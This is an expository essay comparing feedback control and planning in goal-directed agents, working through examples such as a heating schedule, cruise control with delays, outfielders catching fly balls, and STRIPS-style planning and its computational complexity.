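# Feedback Control and Planning in Goal-Directed Agents

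## What a feedback controller and a plan are

Feedback control and planning are two ways an agent can reach a goal. A feedback controller, such as a thermostat, repeatedly measures something, compares it with a target and acts to reduce the difference. A plan, such as a travel itinerary, describes before the agent acts which actions or subgoals to follow and their order or timing.

Feedback control and automated planning developed in different disciplines. Norbert Wiener introduced cybernetics in 1948 as a framework for systems whose actions affect what they observe next (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026, *Physical AI*), and control engineering continues the study of feedback. Automated planning belongs to artificial intelligence. *A Concise Introduction to Models and Methods for Automated Planning* (Geffner and Bonet, 2013) names the General Problem Solver of 1959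 as the first automated planner. Control theorists may use "policy" or "control law" for what AI researchers call a plan, and *Planning to Plan* (LaValle, 2020) treats "robot", "agent" and "controller" as interchangeable names for whatever makes the decisions. People who disagree about whether agents need plans may therefore only be using different words for the same thing.

### The basic terms

The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* gives a broad definition of an agent as "something that acts in an environment". Its examples include worms, dogs, thermostats, companies and countries. A goal is a condition that the agent acts to bring about, and the agent need not have an explicit record of it. *Agents Situated in Environments*, from the same textbook, explains that a thermostat embodies a preference for a pleasant room temperature, and that such preferences often belong to the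 designer.

Some definitions are narrower. The online essay *feedback is central to agency* describes an agent as a device that creates a feedback loop between itself and the world. In *The contours of control*, the philosopher Joshua Shepherd (2013) treats "the capacity to form and commit to plans" as fundamental to agency. Both definitions have their uses, but the first rules out agents without feedback by definition, and Shepherd's rules out agents without plans. The broad definition leaves both possibilities open.

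In a feedback controller the difference between the target value and the measured value is the error. If r(t) is the target at time t and y(t) the measured value, the error is

e(t) = r(t) − y(t).

A room at 12°C with a target of 20°C has an error of 8°C. A disturbance is an outside influence on the outcome that the agent did not choose, such as a gust of wind or a door left open. The controller can correct for a disturbance without identifying it, because the correction depends on the error, not on its cause. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, which summarizes the opening chapter of a control textbook, lists robustness to uncertainty as one of the two key properties of feedback.

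*Physical AI* distinguishes disturbances from measurement noise and model errors, because they can look alike but need different remedies. An open window and a boiler weaker than its label both leave a room cold, and a thermostat compensates for either as long as the boiler has power to spare. But if the thermometer reads two degrees too high, a thermostat set to 20°C will stop heating when the room is only at 18°C.

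Control engineers call a system closed-loop if it measures the output it controls and uses that measurement to determine its action. *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback*, a textbook chapter, gives this definition and calls a system open-loop if it doesn't use such a measurement. The standard examples in *Introduction to Control Systems* are an electric toaster, which is open-loop, and a driver who steers with open eyes, which is closed-loop. Open-loop control suits repeatable settings and movements too fast for any sensor to guide.

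A model is an internal representation of the world that predicts the results of actions. A planner is a process that uses a model to compare possible courses of action and produce a plan. Its horizon is how far ahead it looks. According to *Forward Planning*, the simplest kind of planner takes a description of the starting state, the available actions and the goal, and produces a sequence of actions. *Planning Horizon* uses the term "non-planning agent" for an agent that does not consider the future when it decides what to do.

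Executing a plan means carrying it out in the world. LaValle's *A Plan and Its Execution* (2020) distinguishes a plan from its execution because an agent may execute the same plan many times from the same starting state and, when nature intervenes, pass through different states each time.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation the agent may meet. LaValle (2020), in *A plan*, uses "plan" broadly enough to include such rules, which he also calls feedback plans. Keeping the terms separate is clearer, because a policy specifies a response to each situation but not which situations will arise. Geffner and Bonet distinguish a classical plan, in which the action at step i depends only on i, from a closed-loop controller, in which it depends on the actions and observations up to that point.

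### A house that must be warm by 18:00

Suppose an empty house is at 12°C and must be at 20°C by 18:00, when its owners come home. Normal heating raises the temperature by 2°C an hour, allowing for ordinary heat losses. How should the heating run?

If a house should be at 20°C by 18:00, a thermostat whose target changes to 20°C at 18:00 will heat it too late. Before 18:00 the target is low, the error is zero and the heating stays off. At 18:00 the error jumps to 8°C and the heating comes on, but the house doesn't reach 20°C until 22:00. This happens even though the thermostat is working correctly, because it switches the heating on or off based on the present error, which stays at zero until the house should already be warm.

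A planner can control the same heater with a very small model that consists only of the heating rate, 2°C an hour. It tries different starting times in the model. Starting at 15:00 gives 18°C at 18:00, which is too cold. Starting at 13:00 gives 20°C at 17:00, an hour earlier than needed. Starting at 14:00 gives 20°C at 18:00, so the plan is to switch the heating on at 14:00 and off at 18:00. If nothing unexpected happens, the house will be warm on time.

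Suppose a window blows open at 15:00, when the house has reached 14°C, and takes away 1°C an hour. The house then gains only 1°C an hour, and the unchanged plan brings it to 17°C at 18:00. The plan relied on the assumption that no outside event changes the environment, though its arithmetic was correct. *Deterministic Planning* lists this assumption among the simplifications of basic planning methods.

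An agent that checks the thermometer at 16:00 finds 15°C, where the model predicted 16°C. The cause could be a loss of 1°C an hour since 15:00 or of half a degree an hour since 14:00, and the agent can't tell which from the reading alone. Either way, normal heating will miss the deadline, so the agent switches to boost, which adds 4°C an hour, or 3°C with the window open. At 3°C an hour, the house gains the 5°C it still needs by 17:40. An ordinary thermostat can then hold that temperature until the owners arrive.

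Switching to boost works only if the heater has spare power and the agent checks early enough. If the agent had switched at 16:30, the house would have reached 20°C at exactly 18:00. If it had switched at 17:00, with the house at 16°C, the house would have reached 20°C at 18:20.

A more cautious plan could manage without the thermometer if the owners only want the house to be at least 20°C at 18:00. Planning researchers study fixed action sequences that must reach the goal from every possible starting state and under every possible effect of the actions, a problem Geffner and Bonet call conformant planning. If the window might open at 15:00 or stay shut, starting the heater at 12:30 works, because at 18:00 the house is at 20°C with the window open and 23°C with it shut. If the owners want exactly 20°C, no fixed schedule works on both days, because the open window makes a difference of 3°C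 by 18:00 whatever the heater does. Only a measurement can then tell the two days apart.

The owners could instead leave the target at 20°C all day. The thermostat would then meet the goal without a plan, and it would do better than the unchanged plan on the day of the open window, since normal heating more than covers the loss. But it would also heat an empty house. If fuel were free, or if the owners came home at unpredictable hours, the constant target might well be better. The plan is worth making because the owners also care about waste and know when they will return.

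A stronger version of the objection is to keep the thermostat but move the change of target to 14:00. On a normal day, the house still reaches the target on time. With the window open, the house is at 17°C at 18:00, as it is under the plan, but the heating then stays on and the house reaches 20°C at 21:00. However, someone still had to work out the 14:00 start from the heating rate and the deadline, and the feedback loop then carried out the result.

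We can compare these arrangements using Shepherd's account of control, which measures an agent's control by its success rate over a large and well-chosen set of circumstances. In one of Shepherd's cases, a poor batter shuts his eyes, swings hard and happens to hit a home run. He intended the home run but hardly controlled it. The unchanged heating plan doesn't rely on that sort of luck, since it rests on a sound prediction. But it succeeds only on days when the prediction holds, while the agent that checks at 16:00 succeeds on those days and on some others.

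### Four contrasts that can come apart

Feedback control and planning can differ in four separate ways: whether action depends on fresh measurements, whether the agent compares alternatives, whether it settles anything in advance, and whether it computes before or during action. Any of these can vary while others stay fixed. The house example may suggest that feedback means reacting and planning means thinking ahead, but that description treats the four differences as one.

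| Case | Fresh measurements? | Alternatives compared? | Settled in advance | When the computing happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toaster on a timer | No | No | Heating time | Almost none at any time |
| Thermostat | Yes | No | Target and switching rule | During action |
| Heating plan, unchanged | No | Yes | Actions and their times | Before action |
| Policy from a planner | Yes | Yes, beforehand | A response to each situation | Mostly before action |
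| Replanning at every step | Yes | Yes | Only the next action | During action |
| Replanning from predictions alone | No | Yes | A short stretch of actions | During action |

Measuring a result is different from comparing alternatives. The thermostat measures its result and the toaster doesn't, but neither compares alternatives. In *Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2018) describes the thermostat as a machine that switches between two modes at a minimum and a maximum temperature. His chess-playing robot also takes in new information, the position on the board, but uses it to choose among strategies. This is close to what the AI researcher Abram Demski calls selection, as opposed to control.

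Planning can produce closed-loop controllers as well as open-loop ones. Geffner and Bonet describe a planner as a program that takes in a problem and automatically produces a controller, which is closed-loop wherever the agent will have useful observations. If nothing provides for observation during execution, "straight-line plans are the only form of policy possible" (*Decision-Theoretic Planning*, 2011), so the planner must produce a fixed sequence of actions.

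A planner can also commit to very little in advance. In model predictive control, which engineers use in robots and other systems, the controller computes a sequence of future actions, carries out only the first, measures the result and computes a new sequence. It may compare alternatives that extend far into the future, but it commits to only one step at a time. By contrast, when the heating agent switches to boost at 16:00, it may commit to its actions for the next two hours, even though it is already acting. An agent can therefore compute while it acts and still decide some actions in advance.

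The last two rows of the table differ mainly in their use of fresh measurements, and a recent experiment compared them directly. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tested planners that use a learned model to predict the consequences of actions. In the "pure imagination" condition, the planner received only the first observation and then planned from its own predicted states, so errors could build up over as many as 100 control steps. When it planned five steps ahead, it succeeded in 23% of episodes. Replanning from a real observation after every step helped only a little at that range, because the planner was still comparing a short predicted path with a distant target. When it planned thirty steps ahead, fresh observations raised success from 36% to 52%, with 70 episodes changing from failure to success and 20 from success to failure. The experiment shows that measurement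 and look-ahead contribute separately, and that having plenty of one does not make up for having too little of the other.

The distinction between open-loop and closed-loop control is less sharp in practice than in the definitions. *Physical AI* calls it "a design spectrum rather than a dichotomy", since a robot can carry out a precomputed movement inside a slower loop that corrects it. Asking which parts of an agent's behaviour depend on measurements, and how often, is therefore more useful than classifying whole agents as open-loop or closed-loop.

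Two questions remain. The first is how feedback control and planning differ in what they require, what they can achieve, and where they fail. The second is in what sense an agent with complex, long-term goals might need both.

Several sources give strong answers to the second question. LaValle (2020), in *Motivation*, holds that most problems in the physical world call for some form of feedback, because future states are unpredictable. Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, in a passage reprinted in *Deterministic Planning*, imagine a tribe preparing to hunt a mammoth and argue that a thinking entity can accomplish something so large only by planning in advance. *Physical AI* says of purely reactive and purely deliberative control that "Neither is sufficient alone." But the word "need" has several meanings. A plan isn't strictly necessary to keep the house warm, since a constant target would do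 that, and on a calm day neither is a thermometer. Both are useful, though, for warming the house on time and without waste on a day when a window may blow open.

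## How a feedback loop reaches a goal without a plan

A car's cruise control shows the arithmetic of a feedback loop more clearly than a household thermostat does, because it can respond strongly to a large error and weakly to a small one, while the thermostat can only switch the heating on or off.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a driver sets a target speed r of 65 miles per hour. On each turn of the loop, the controller measures the speed y and makes a correction u in proportion to the error e = r − y:

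u = K·e.

The constant K is the gain, which determines how strongly the controller responds to an error of a given size. For simplicity, let K be 0.5 and let u be the speed in mph that the engine adds during one turn. A negative u slows the car.

At 57 mph the error is 8, so the correction is 4 and the car reaches 61. The controller measures again, finds an error of 4 and adds 2, which brings the car to 63. The next speeds are 64 and 64.5, as each correction halves the remaining error. The controller neither stores this sequence of speeds nor works it out beforehand. If the car had started at 75, the same rule would have slowed it toward the same target.

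Now suppose the car has settled at 65 mph when it meets a hill that slows it by 2 mph every turn. Without a controller, its speed would fall to 63, 61, 59 and so on. With the controller, the car still loses 2 mph on the first turn because there is no error yet to correct, but the correction then grows with the error. The speed falls to 63, 62, 61.5 and 61.25, and eventually settles at 61, where the error is 4 mph and the correction of 2 mph offsets the effect of the hill.

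A headwind of the same strength would have produced the same figures. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, a chapter of *The Things We Do*, adds a heavy trailer, a leaking tyre and a fouled spark plug to the list of disturbances that cruise control can offset without detecting them. The chapter also points out that a steady speed lets us predict how long a journey will take but not how much fuel it will use, because the fuel supply must vary with the road and the weather.

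The car on the hill is still 4 mph too slow. If a disturbance takes away d on every turn, this kind of controller settles with an error of d/K, because the correction lasts only as long as the error does. Engineers often add a second term that sums past errors, so the correction keeps growing until the error is gone. A simpler remedy is to raise the gain, K. With K = 1 the car would settle at 63 mph, and with K = 1.5 at about 63.7. But a high gain is dangerous if the measurements arrive late.

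### Delay and oscillation

The table shows the car's speed after it starts at 57 mph on a flat road. In the last three columns, the controller acts on the speed it measured one turn earlier.

| Turn | K = 0.5, no delay | K = 1.5, no delay | K = 0.5, one turn late | K = 1, one turn late | K = 1.5, one turn late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57 | 57 | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| 1 | 61 | 69 | 61 | 65 | 69 |
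| 2 | 63 | 63 | 65 | 73 | 81 |
| 3 | 64 | 66 | 67 | 73 | 75 |
| 4 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 67 | 65 | 51 |
| 5 | 64.8 | 65.3 | 66 | 57 | 36 |
| 6 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 65 | 57 | 57 |

With K = 1 and a delay of one turn, the car reaches exactly 65 after the first turn, but the controller is still acting on the old reading of 57 and adds another 8 mph. It doesn't respond to the reading of 73 until the car has spent two turns at that speed, and its corrections then take the car below the target. The speed swings between 57 and 73 forever. With K = 1.5 the swings grow, and the speed reaches 100 mph on the seventh turn. With the same K and no delay, the car gets within half a mile per hour of the target in four turns. In this simple model, the speed settles at the target if K is below 2 with no delay, but a one-turn delay lowers that limit to 1.

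In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow described the same failure in an imagined machine that steers towards a moving light. If the machine overshoots, the light gives it a stronger signal to turn back, so it overshoots further on the other side and eventually misses the light. They compared this machine with patients who have a diseased cerebellum, a part of the brain behind the brainstem. These patients show no obvious trouble at rest, but when they lift a glass of water to drink, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

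### Purpose with and without feedback

More broadly, Rosenblueth and colleagues wanted to make "purpose" a respectable scientific term, so their 1943 paper classified behaviour from the outside, without asking what an object is made of. They first separated active behaviour, in which the object itself supplies the energy, from passive behaviour, such as that of a thrown stone. They called active behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else. A torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful by this definition. A roulette wheel is designed not to be, and a clock, though it serves its owner's purpose, has none of its own because its movement has no final condition.

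"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" divides purposeful behaviour into behaviour with feedback and behaviour without it. With feedback, signals from the goal modify what the object does while it is doing it. Feedback behaviour may be predictive or non-predictive. An amoeba following the source that attracts it and a bloodhound following a scent are non-predictive, whereas a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is about to be. The paper calls the cat's pursuit first-order prediction, because the cat has to foresee only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone.

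"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" states that "all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back", meaning feedback that reduces the error. Yet a few lines later it gives examples of purposeful behaviour without feedback, which is a central difficulty for the scheme. In one example, a snake strikes at a frog too fast for nerve impulses to travel from its eye to its muscles in time to change the movement.

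The two statements are hard to reconcile, even though the paper requires signals from the goal only "at some time". The snake sees the frog before it strikes, and it can strike again if it misses, so a loop of sorts runs from one strike to the next. But the look beforehand is only a measurement. It can't correct the strike, because the strike has not yet produced an error. The paper's other example is even harder to reconcile. It describes a machine that is insensitive to light but that someone sets to hit a luminous object. The machine receives no signal from its goal at any time, and any feedback occurred in the person who aimed it.

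"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" lists throwing, slinging and archery as predictive feedback behaviour, but nobody can correct a stone or an arrow in flight, so the person must aim by careful prediction. It's safer to conclude that a purposeful act needs information about its goal, which can come from feedback during the act or from prediction. The cat uses both, but it need not be planning in the sense used here, since it can extrapolate the mouse's path without comparing different ways of catching it.

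In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) criticised the scheme's definitions. He observed that any change of an object relative to its surroundings counts as behaviour under the scheme, so a still object would be "behaving" if other things moved around it. He also noted that "correlation" is never defined, and he took the word to mean only that two things stand in some mutual relationship. On that reading, the definition of purpose excludes very little. A clockwork toy that runs across the floor until it jams against a chair supplies its own energy and ends in a definite spatial relation to another object, but few people would say that it was trying to reach the chair.

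In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that Taylor seemed to object to nearly everything in their earlier paper. They defended their criteria and complained that Taylor had offered no conception of purpose of his own. Taylor agreed that the complaint was fair and that the reply had cleared up some difficulties, but he held that the fundamental questions remained.

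Taylor's objection is strong against the idea of a final correlation but weaker against feedback, because we can test for feedback by interfering. The torpedo turns if we move its target, whereas the toy runs straight on if we move the chair. A weight hanging on a spring is harder to classify because it returns to its resting place after we push it. In a comment on Andrew Wilson's blog post *A Quick Review and Analysis of Perceptual Control Theory* (2016), the psychologist Richard Marken argued that a spring still doesn't control anything. He wrote that a push displaces the weight in full and the weight comes back only when the push ends, whereas a thermostat opposes a disturbance while it lasts.

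This contrast is too sharp. Under a steady pull, a spring stretches by the force divided by its stiffness, and on a steady hill, our cruise control falls short by d divided by K, so both partly give way. Two other differences distinguish them better. The car draws on its own fuel, while the spring returns only the energy that someone put into it, and the driver can change the target from 65 to 55 without rebuilding anything.

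### Perceptual control theory

A driver sets the target speed for cruise control. The engineer William Powers based a general theory of behaviour on the question of who sets people's own targets. He published a first version with Robert Clark and Robert McFarland in 1960 and set it out at length in his 1973 book *Behavior: The Control of Perception*. The theory, now called perceptual control theory, holds that organisms act to keep their perceptions at values they set themselves.

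Powers (1993), in *The Dispute Over Control Theory*, explained that psychologists had misread the engineers' diagrams. In those diagrams, the "input" is the target a user sets, and the "output" is the quantity the user wants to control, such as room temperature. Psychologists took the input to be a stimulus and the output to be a movement, so they saw a stimulus–response device with a feedback wire attached. Powers redrew the loop with the organism on one side of a line and its environment on the other. An action and a disturbance both affect the same quantity in the environment, and the senses usually register only the combined result. The loop therefore controls what it senses, and the movements have to vary to counter the disturbance.

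The targets come from other loops. Suppose a driver wants to stay 40 metres behind the car in front and sees that the gap has shrunk to 30. The loop that controls the gap only lowers the target speed, from 65 to 60 mph. The car is now 5 mph too fast, so the speed loop lowers the target for the foot's pressure on the pedal, and another loop relaxes the leg muscles until the felt pressure matches. If the pedal is stiff, the lowest loop supplies more force, and the higher loops need no information about the pedal. A commenter on Wilson's post lists eleven levels in the theory, from the intensity of a single sensation up to principles and "system concepts".

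This mechanism explains how an organism can pursue a fairly abstract goal without planning its movements in advance. It can be tested by gently disturbing a quantity that someone is thought to be controlling. If they are controlling it, they should act to cancel that disturbance but not disturbances of anything else.

The main criticism of perceptual control theory is that it does not identify which quantities organisms control. Wilson accepts that behaviour is closed-loop control but argues that the theory lacks an account of the information available in a given task. Without one, a modeller can choose a variable, fit the data and learn little about the real mechanism. His example is an experiment in which people turn two flags in rhythm. As the speed rises, people who began with the flags in opposite phase tend to slip into turning them symmetrically. Marken's model reproduced some of the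 results but not this switch, which Wilson regards as a signature of such movements. He concludes that people do not control the quantities that the model controls.

Marken replied that the equations constrain the theory severely, and that looking for the controlled variable guides discovery. He has a point about the research programme, since the disturbance test gives an experimenter something definite to do. But his reply doesn't answer Wilson's complaint about the flags, where the model failed on a known result. The theory gives only the form of an explanation, so experiments have to identify the controlled variable. Catching a ball is one of the tasks most studied this way.

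### Catching a fly ball

A baseball outfielder running a long way to catch a high ball might predict from the early part of its flight where it will land, and run there. Alternatively, the fielder might keep adjusting their running to correct some feature of the ball's motion as they see it, and arrive at the right place without working out where it was.

In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman found a feature that would do. Let α be the angle at which the fielder looks up at the ball. As McLeod and Dienes state Chapman's result, for a ball in parabolic flight the acceleration of tan α is zero if, and only if, the fielder is standing where the ball will land. A simple case shows why. Suppose the ball stays in the air for 4 seconds, travels 10 metres per second horizontally and falls with a gravity of 10 m/s². After 1, 2 and 3 seconds it is 15, 20 and 15 metres above eye level. Dividing each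 height by the ball's horizontal distance from a fielder who stands still gives tan α:

| Time | Standing at the landing place | Standing 10 m too far back | Standing 5 m too far forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| 2 s | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 3 s | 1.50 | 0.75 | 3.00 |

If the fielder is standing where the ball will land, the value climbs steadily. If the fielder is too far back, the climb slows, and if the fielder is too far forward, it speeds up. The fielder therefore runs forward when the climb slows and backward when it speeds up. This rule, which researchers call optical acceleration cancellation, works like cruise control, with optical acceleration as the measured quantity and zero as the target.

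Researchers can't easily test the rule against prediction on ordinary fly balls, because both produce catches and similar running paths. In 2009, Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren used virtual reality to separate the two. According to Brown University (2010), eight baseball and four softball players from varsity teams wore headsets and ran freely in a room 40 feet square to catch simulated balls. On some trials the ball followed a physically impossible path. A fielder who predicts the landing place from normal physics should then run to the wrong spot, while a fielder who cancels optical acceleration should respond to the altered image. The researchers recorded head and glove positions and found that the players ran forward or backward as the cancellation rule predicts. The results also counted against a rival feedback rule, in which fielders run so that the ball's image traces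 a straight line. Warren concluded that fielders don't need heavy mental computation to predict the landing point.

Professional players' mistakes also suggest that fielders use the visual rule. *Paradoxical pop-ups* (2008) analysed very high balls whose spin bends their path into cusps and loops near the top. These paths mislead a fielder who relies on the visual rule, and the paper attributes some of the back-and-forth running seen under such balls to this effect. This is weaker evidence than the virtual-reality experiment, because a fielder with a poor mental model of spin might also run back and forth.

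Willie Mays's catch in the 1954 World Series is a counterexample. He turned his back on a deep fly ball, ran to the fence and caught the ball over his shoulder, so he can't have been tracking it continuously. *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running* describes an opposing view, based on such cases, that fielders look at the ball, predict where it will come down, run there at full speed and wait. According to Brown University, fielders rarely turn their backs, and Mays may have been lucky. Still, the catch suggests that people can manage without continuous feedback, even if they usually don't.

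A recent experiment changed this account more substantially. In *The predictive outfielder*, Aguado and López-Moliner (2025) varied the strength of gravity in virtual reality, because predicting the landing point depends on gravity and the cancellation rule makes no explicit use of it. They analysed data from eleven participants, who each faced 900 trials. A simulated football came towards the participant from 40 metres away, under normal gravity or gravity 10% weaker or stronger, and landed 3 metres from the participant's starting position. The ball disappeared for the last tenth of its flight. Participants went to where they thought it would land and pressed a button when they thought it had come back down to eye height.

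The authors compared a version of the cancellation rule with a model that keeps predicting. At launch the model estimates the remaining flight time as

T = 2s·γ′ / (g·θ),

where s is the ball's diameter, θ the angle it takes up in the field of view, γ′ the rate at which the line of sight rises, and g the strength of gravity. The formula is less mysterious than it looks. Dividing s by θ gives the distance to the ball, multiplying that by γ′ gives its upward speed, and a ball that leaves with upward speed v comes back down after 2v/g. From T the model works out how far away the ball will land, and it divides that distance by T to get the speed at which to run. It then repeats the calculation with new visual information as the runner moves.

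Stronger gravity made participants curve more when they ran forward and less when they ran backward. The cancellation rule predicted symmetrical changes in the two directions, and giving it more adjustable parameters didn't remove the mismatch. The predictive model reproduced the pattern when it weighted Earth's gravity at about 0.19 and the simulated gravity at 0.81. It also explained slightly more of the variation in running speed, about 98% against 94% to 96%. Aguado and López-Moliner point out that the two models make almost the same predictions under normal gravity, so the 2009 experiment, which didn't vary gravity, could not have distinguished between them.

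These results support the idea that people predict where the ball will land, but not that they choose a landing place at the start and then run to it. Someone who did that would have good reason to run straight, but the participants ran in curves, as fielders did in earlier studies. The best-performing model is itself a feedback loop whose error is the predicted distance to the landing place. In the 1943 paper's terms, the fielder is more like the cat, which runs toward where the mouse will be, than the amoeba. The experiment is limited by its very short runs and by a simulated ball that met no air resistance.

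Other work suggests that people shift between feedback and prediction as the available information changes. *Filling gaps in visual motion for target capture* reviews a study in which people intercepted simulated fly balls that either stayed visible or vanished before landing. They combined feedback with prediction when they could see the ball and relied mostly on prediction when they couldn't. *Computational elements of natural vision* discusses a model that treats catching as optimal feedback control under uncertainty. Its simulated catcher behaves as if it followed the various visual rules, but it doesn't measure the angles used in those rules. A fielder may therefore not be using the rule that describes their path.

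### The limits of the loop

Even a fielder's feedback loop has to cope with the delay between seeing and moving. Kistemaker, Faber and Beek (2009) noted in *Catching fly balls* that studies supporting Chapman's rule had ignored this delay, and they built a simulated catcher to test whether the rule still held. A delay of a fifth of a second matters to a runner, and many goals involve delays of months.

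In the cruise-control model, longer measurement delays require a lower gain K for the loop to settle. K must be below 2 when measurements are fresh, 1 when they are one turn late, about 0.62 when they are two turns late, and about 0.15 when they are ten turns late. But a low gain corrects disturbances weakly. On the hill that takes 2 mph per turn, a gain of less than 0.15 leaves the car more than 13 mph too slow. Summing past errors would remove that shortfall only slowly, because the sum also relies on old measurements. To respond both quickly and steadily, the controller needs a model that predicts the effects of corrections it has already made.

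A feedback loop also needs an error to correct. The fielder has one almost as soon as the ball leaves the bat, but the thermostat in the earlier example had none until 18:00, when it was too late. Similarly, someone who will need a visa in June has no error to correct in January. If we gave that person the target "have a visa by March", ordinary feedback might then work, through reminders and repeated visits to the consulate. But that target comes from a prediction about June and an estimate of how long the consulate takes.

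Feedback reduces errors only after they occur, so it works poorly for steps that can't be undone. If cruise control makes a car go too fast, it can correct the speed on the next pass through the loop. But a carpenter who measures a board only after cutting it may find it 3 centimetres too short, and no further pass will lengthen it. It helps to measure carefully first, or to cut the board slightly too long and plane it down, which replaces one large irreversible step with many small ones. A surgeon choosing which organ to remove can't divide the step this way.

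A feedback loop that steers an agent toward a goal doesn't necessarily show whether the agent can reach it. A fielder following the cancellation rule would chase a ball that nobody could reach. In *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017) examined whether fielders judge if a ball is catchable by combining optical acceleration with the limits of their own running, and concluded that they don't. A fielder who can tell early that a ball is out of reach can save the effort and prepare to stop it on the bounce.

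The simple loop fails when an agent has to move away from its goal to reach it. A driver who has just missed the exit for a town must drive on to the next one and turn round. If the error is the straight-line distance to the town, driving on increases it, so a controller that only reduces the error would stop the car on the motorway. Measuring the distance along the route instead solves this problem, because that distance falls all the way to the town. Feedback can then guide the whole trip, but only after someone has used a map to compare the routes.

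## How a plan is made, and why it can be made apart from acting

A driver comparing routes on a map considers several sequences of turns and follows only one. For a program to do the same, someone must write down the starting state, the goal and the available actions in a form it can use. *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) introduced the classic notation.

### What goes into a planner and what comes out

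STRIPS, short for Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, planned for a robot that moved between places and pushed boxes. It describes a situation as a set of logical statements. If the robot is at place a, box B at b and box C at c, the starting state is

ATR(a), AT(B, b), AT(C, c).

ATR gives the robot's position and AT gives an object's position. The goal "both boxes at a" is written in the same form, as AT(B, a) and AT(C, a). It does not specify the robot's final position, so any state that contains both statements satisfies it.

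An operator is the program's description of an action. Its preconditions are the statements that must hold before the action. Its effects consist of a delete list, which removes statements that may no longer be true, and an add list, which puts in the new ones. The operator push(k, m, n), for pushing object k from place m to place n, looks like this:

- Preconditions: ATR(m), AT(k, m)
- Delete list: ATR(m), AT(k, m)
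- Add list: ATR(n), AT(k, n)

The program fills in particular objects and places for k, m and n. Without the delete list, the program would record the robot and the box as each being in two places after a push. A simpler operator, goto(m, n), moves only the robot.

The planner's output is a sequence of operators. For the two boxes, four are enough:

| Step | Robot | Box B | Box C |
|---|---|---|---|
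| Start | a | b | c |
| goto(a, b) | b | b | c |
| push(B, b, a) | a | a | c |
| goto(a, c) | c | a | c |
| push(C, c, a) | a | a | a |

When the robot pushes box B, box C stays at c, and a program that reasons by logic needs some way to infer this. An earlier system by Cordell Green needed a separate rule for everything that an action left unchanged, a difficulty known as the frame problem. The first report on the new program, *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), instead adopts the convention that whatever an operator's lists don't mention stays as it was. This saves a great deal of work, but it assumes that the lists cover everything the action changes. If a cable joins the two boxes, pushing B will drag C along and the table will be wrong.

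Fikes and Nilsson also separate an operator from the "action routine" that goes with it. Running a routine moves the robot, whereas applying an operator only changes the statements in the program. The robot can therefore stand still while the program works out the whole table.

### Finding a way round a wall

Suppose an agent moves on a grid one square at a time, up, down, left or right. It starts at (0,0) and has to reach (4,0). A wall fills the squares with x = 2 from y = −2 to y = 2.

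An agent that only makes moves that reduce its distance to the goal gets stuck at (1,0). The wall blocks the square to the right, and each of the other three moves would take the agent further from the goal.

A planner can find a way round by breadth-first search. It first finds every square the agent could reach in one move, then every new square it could reach in two, and so on. For each new square, it records the square that led to it. There are four squares at one move, seven at two and nine at three. After searching out to nine moves, the planner has found 158 squares, including the start. It finds the goal at ten moves and traces the route back through its records.

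A search that tries "up" first and "right" second returns three moves up, four to the right and three down. The first three moves increase the agent's straight-line distance from the goal from 4 squares to 5. Some of the 32 ten-move routes begin with a step to the right, but all include three moves away from the goal before they pass the wall. The search would have found any shorter route first, so none exists.

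This search took little computation because the grid is small and many routes lead to the same squares. With four possible moves at each step, there are about a million sequences of ten moves and a trillion sequences of twenty. The planner ignores squares it has already reached, so for ten moves it considers fewer than 200 squares instead of a million sequences. This helps less when the planner has more things to track. On a floor of 100 squares, a robot and five boxes can be in about 100⁶ arrangements, which is a trillion, and each further box multiplies that number by about 100. A longer horizon brings more of these arrangements within reach.

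Fikes and Nilsson expected so many operators to apply in each state that breadth-first search would be impractical. STRIPS instead uses means-ends analysis, which looks for a part of the goal that is not yet true and an operator that would make it true. In the box example, AT(B, a) is not yet true, and push(B, b, a) would make it true. That operator requires the robot to be at b, so getting there becomes a subgoal, and STRIPS selects goto(a, b) to achieve it. The program therefore selects push before goto, although goto comes first in the plan.

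Means-ends analysis often shortens the search, but any such method is limited in what it can guarantee. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) proved that telling whether a STRIPS problem has a solution is PSPACE-complete when the problem's statements are only about particular, named things. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of these, and no known algorithm solves all their instances in polynomial time. The result holds even if every action has at most two preconditions and two effects.

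Planning is hard partly because a short problem can have a very long solution. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Ten disks take 1,023 moves and twenty take 1,048,575. Bylander describes a way to check whether such a plan exists without writing it down. To find out whether the goal can be reached within 1,024 steps, a program tries every possible state as the halfway point and checks whether each half can be completed within 512 steps. It splits each half the same way, reaching single steps after ten rounds of splitting. The program only has to store a handful of states at a time, but it may repeat an enormous amount of work.

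Some restricted problems are much easier. An efficient method exists if every action changes only one thing and never requires anything to be false. A slightly modified version of restacking toy blocks meets these conditions, because we can always put all the blocks on the table and build the new stacks from there. Finding the shortest plan can still be hard even when finding some plan is easy. Researchers are still studying the case in which each action has one precondition and one effect, the subject of *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026).

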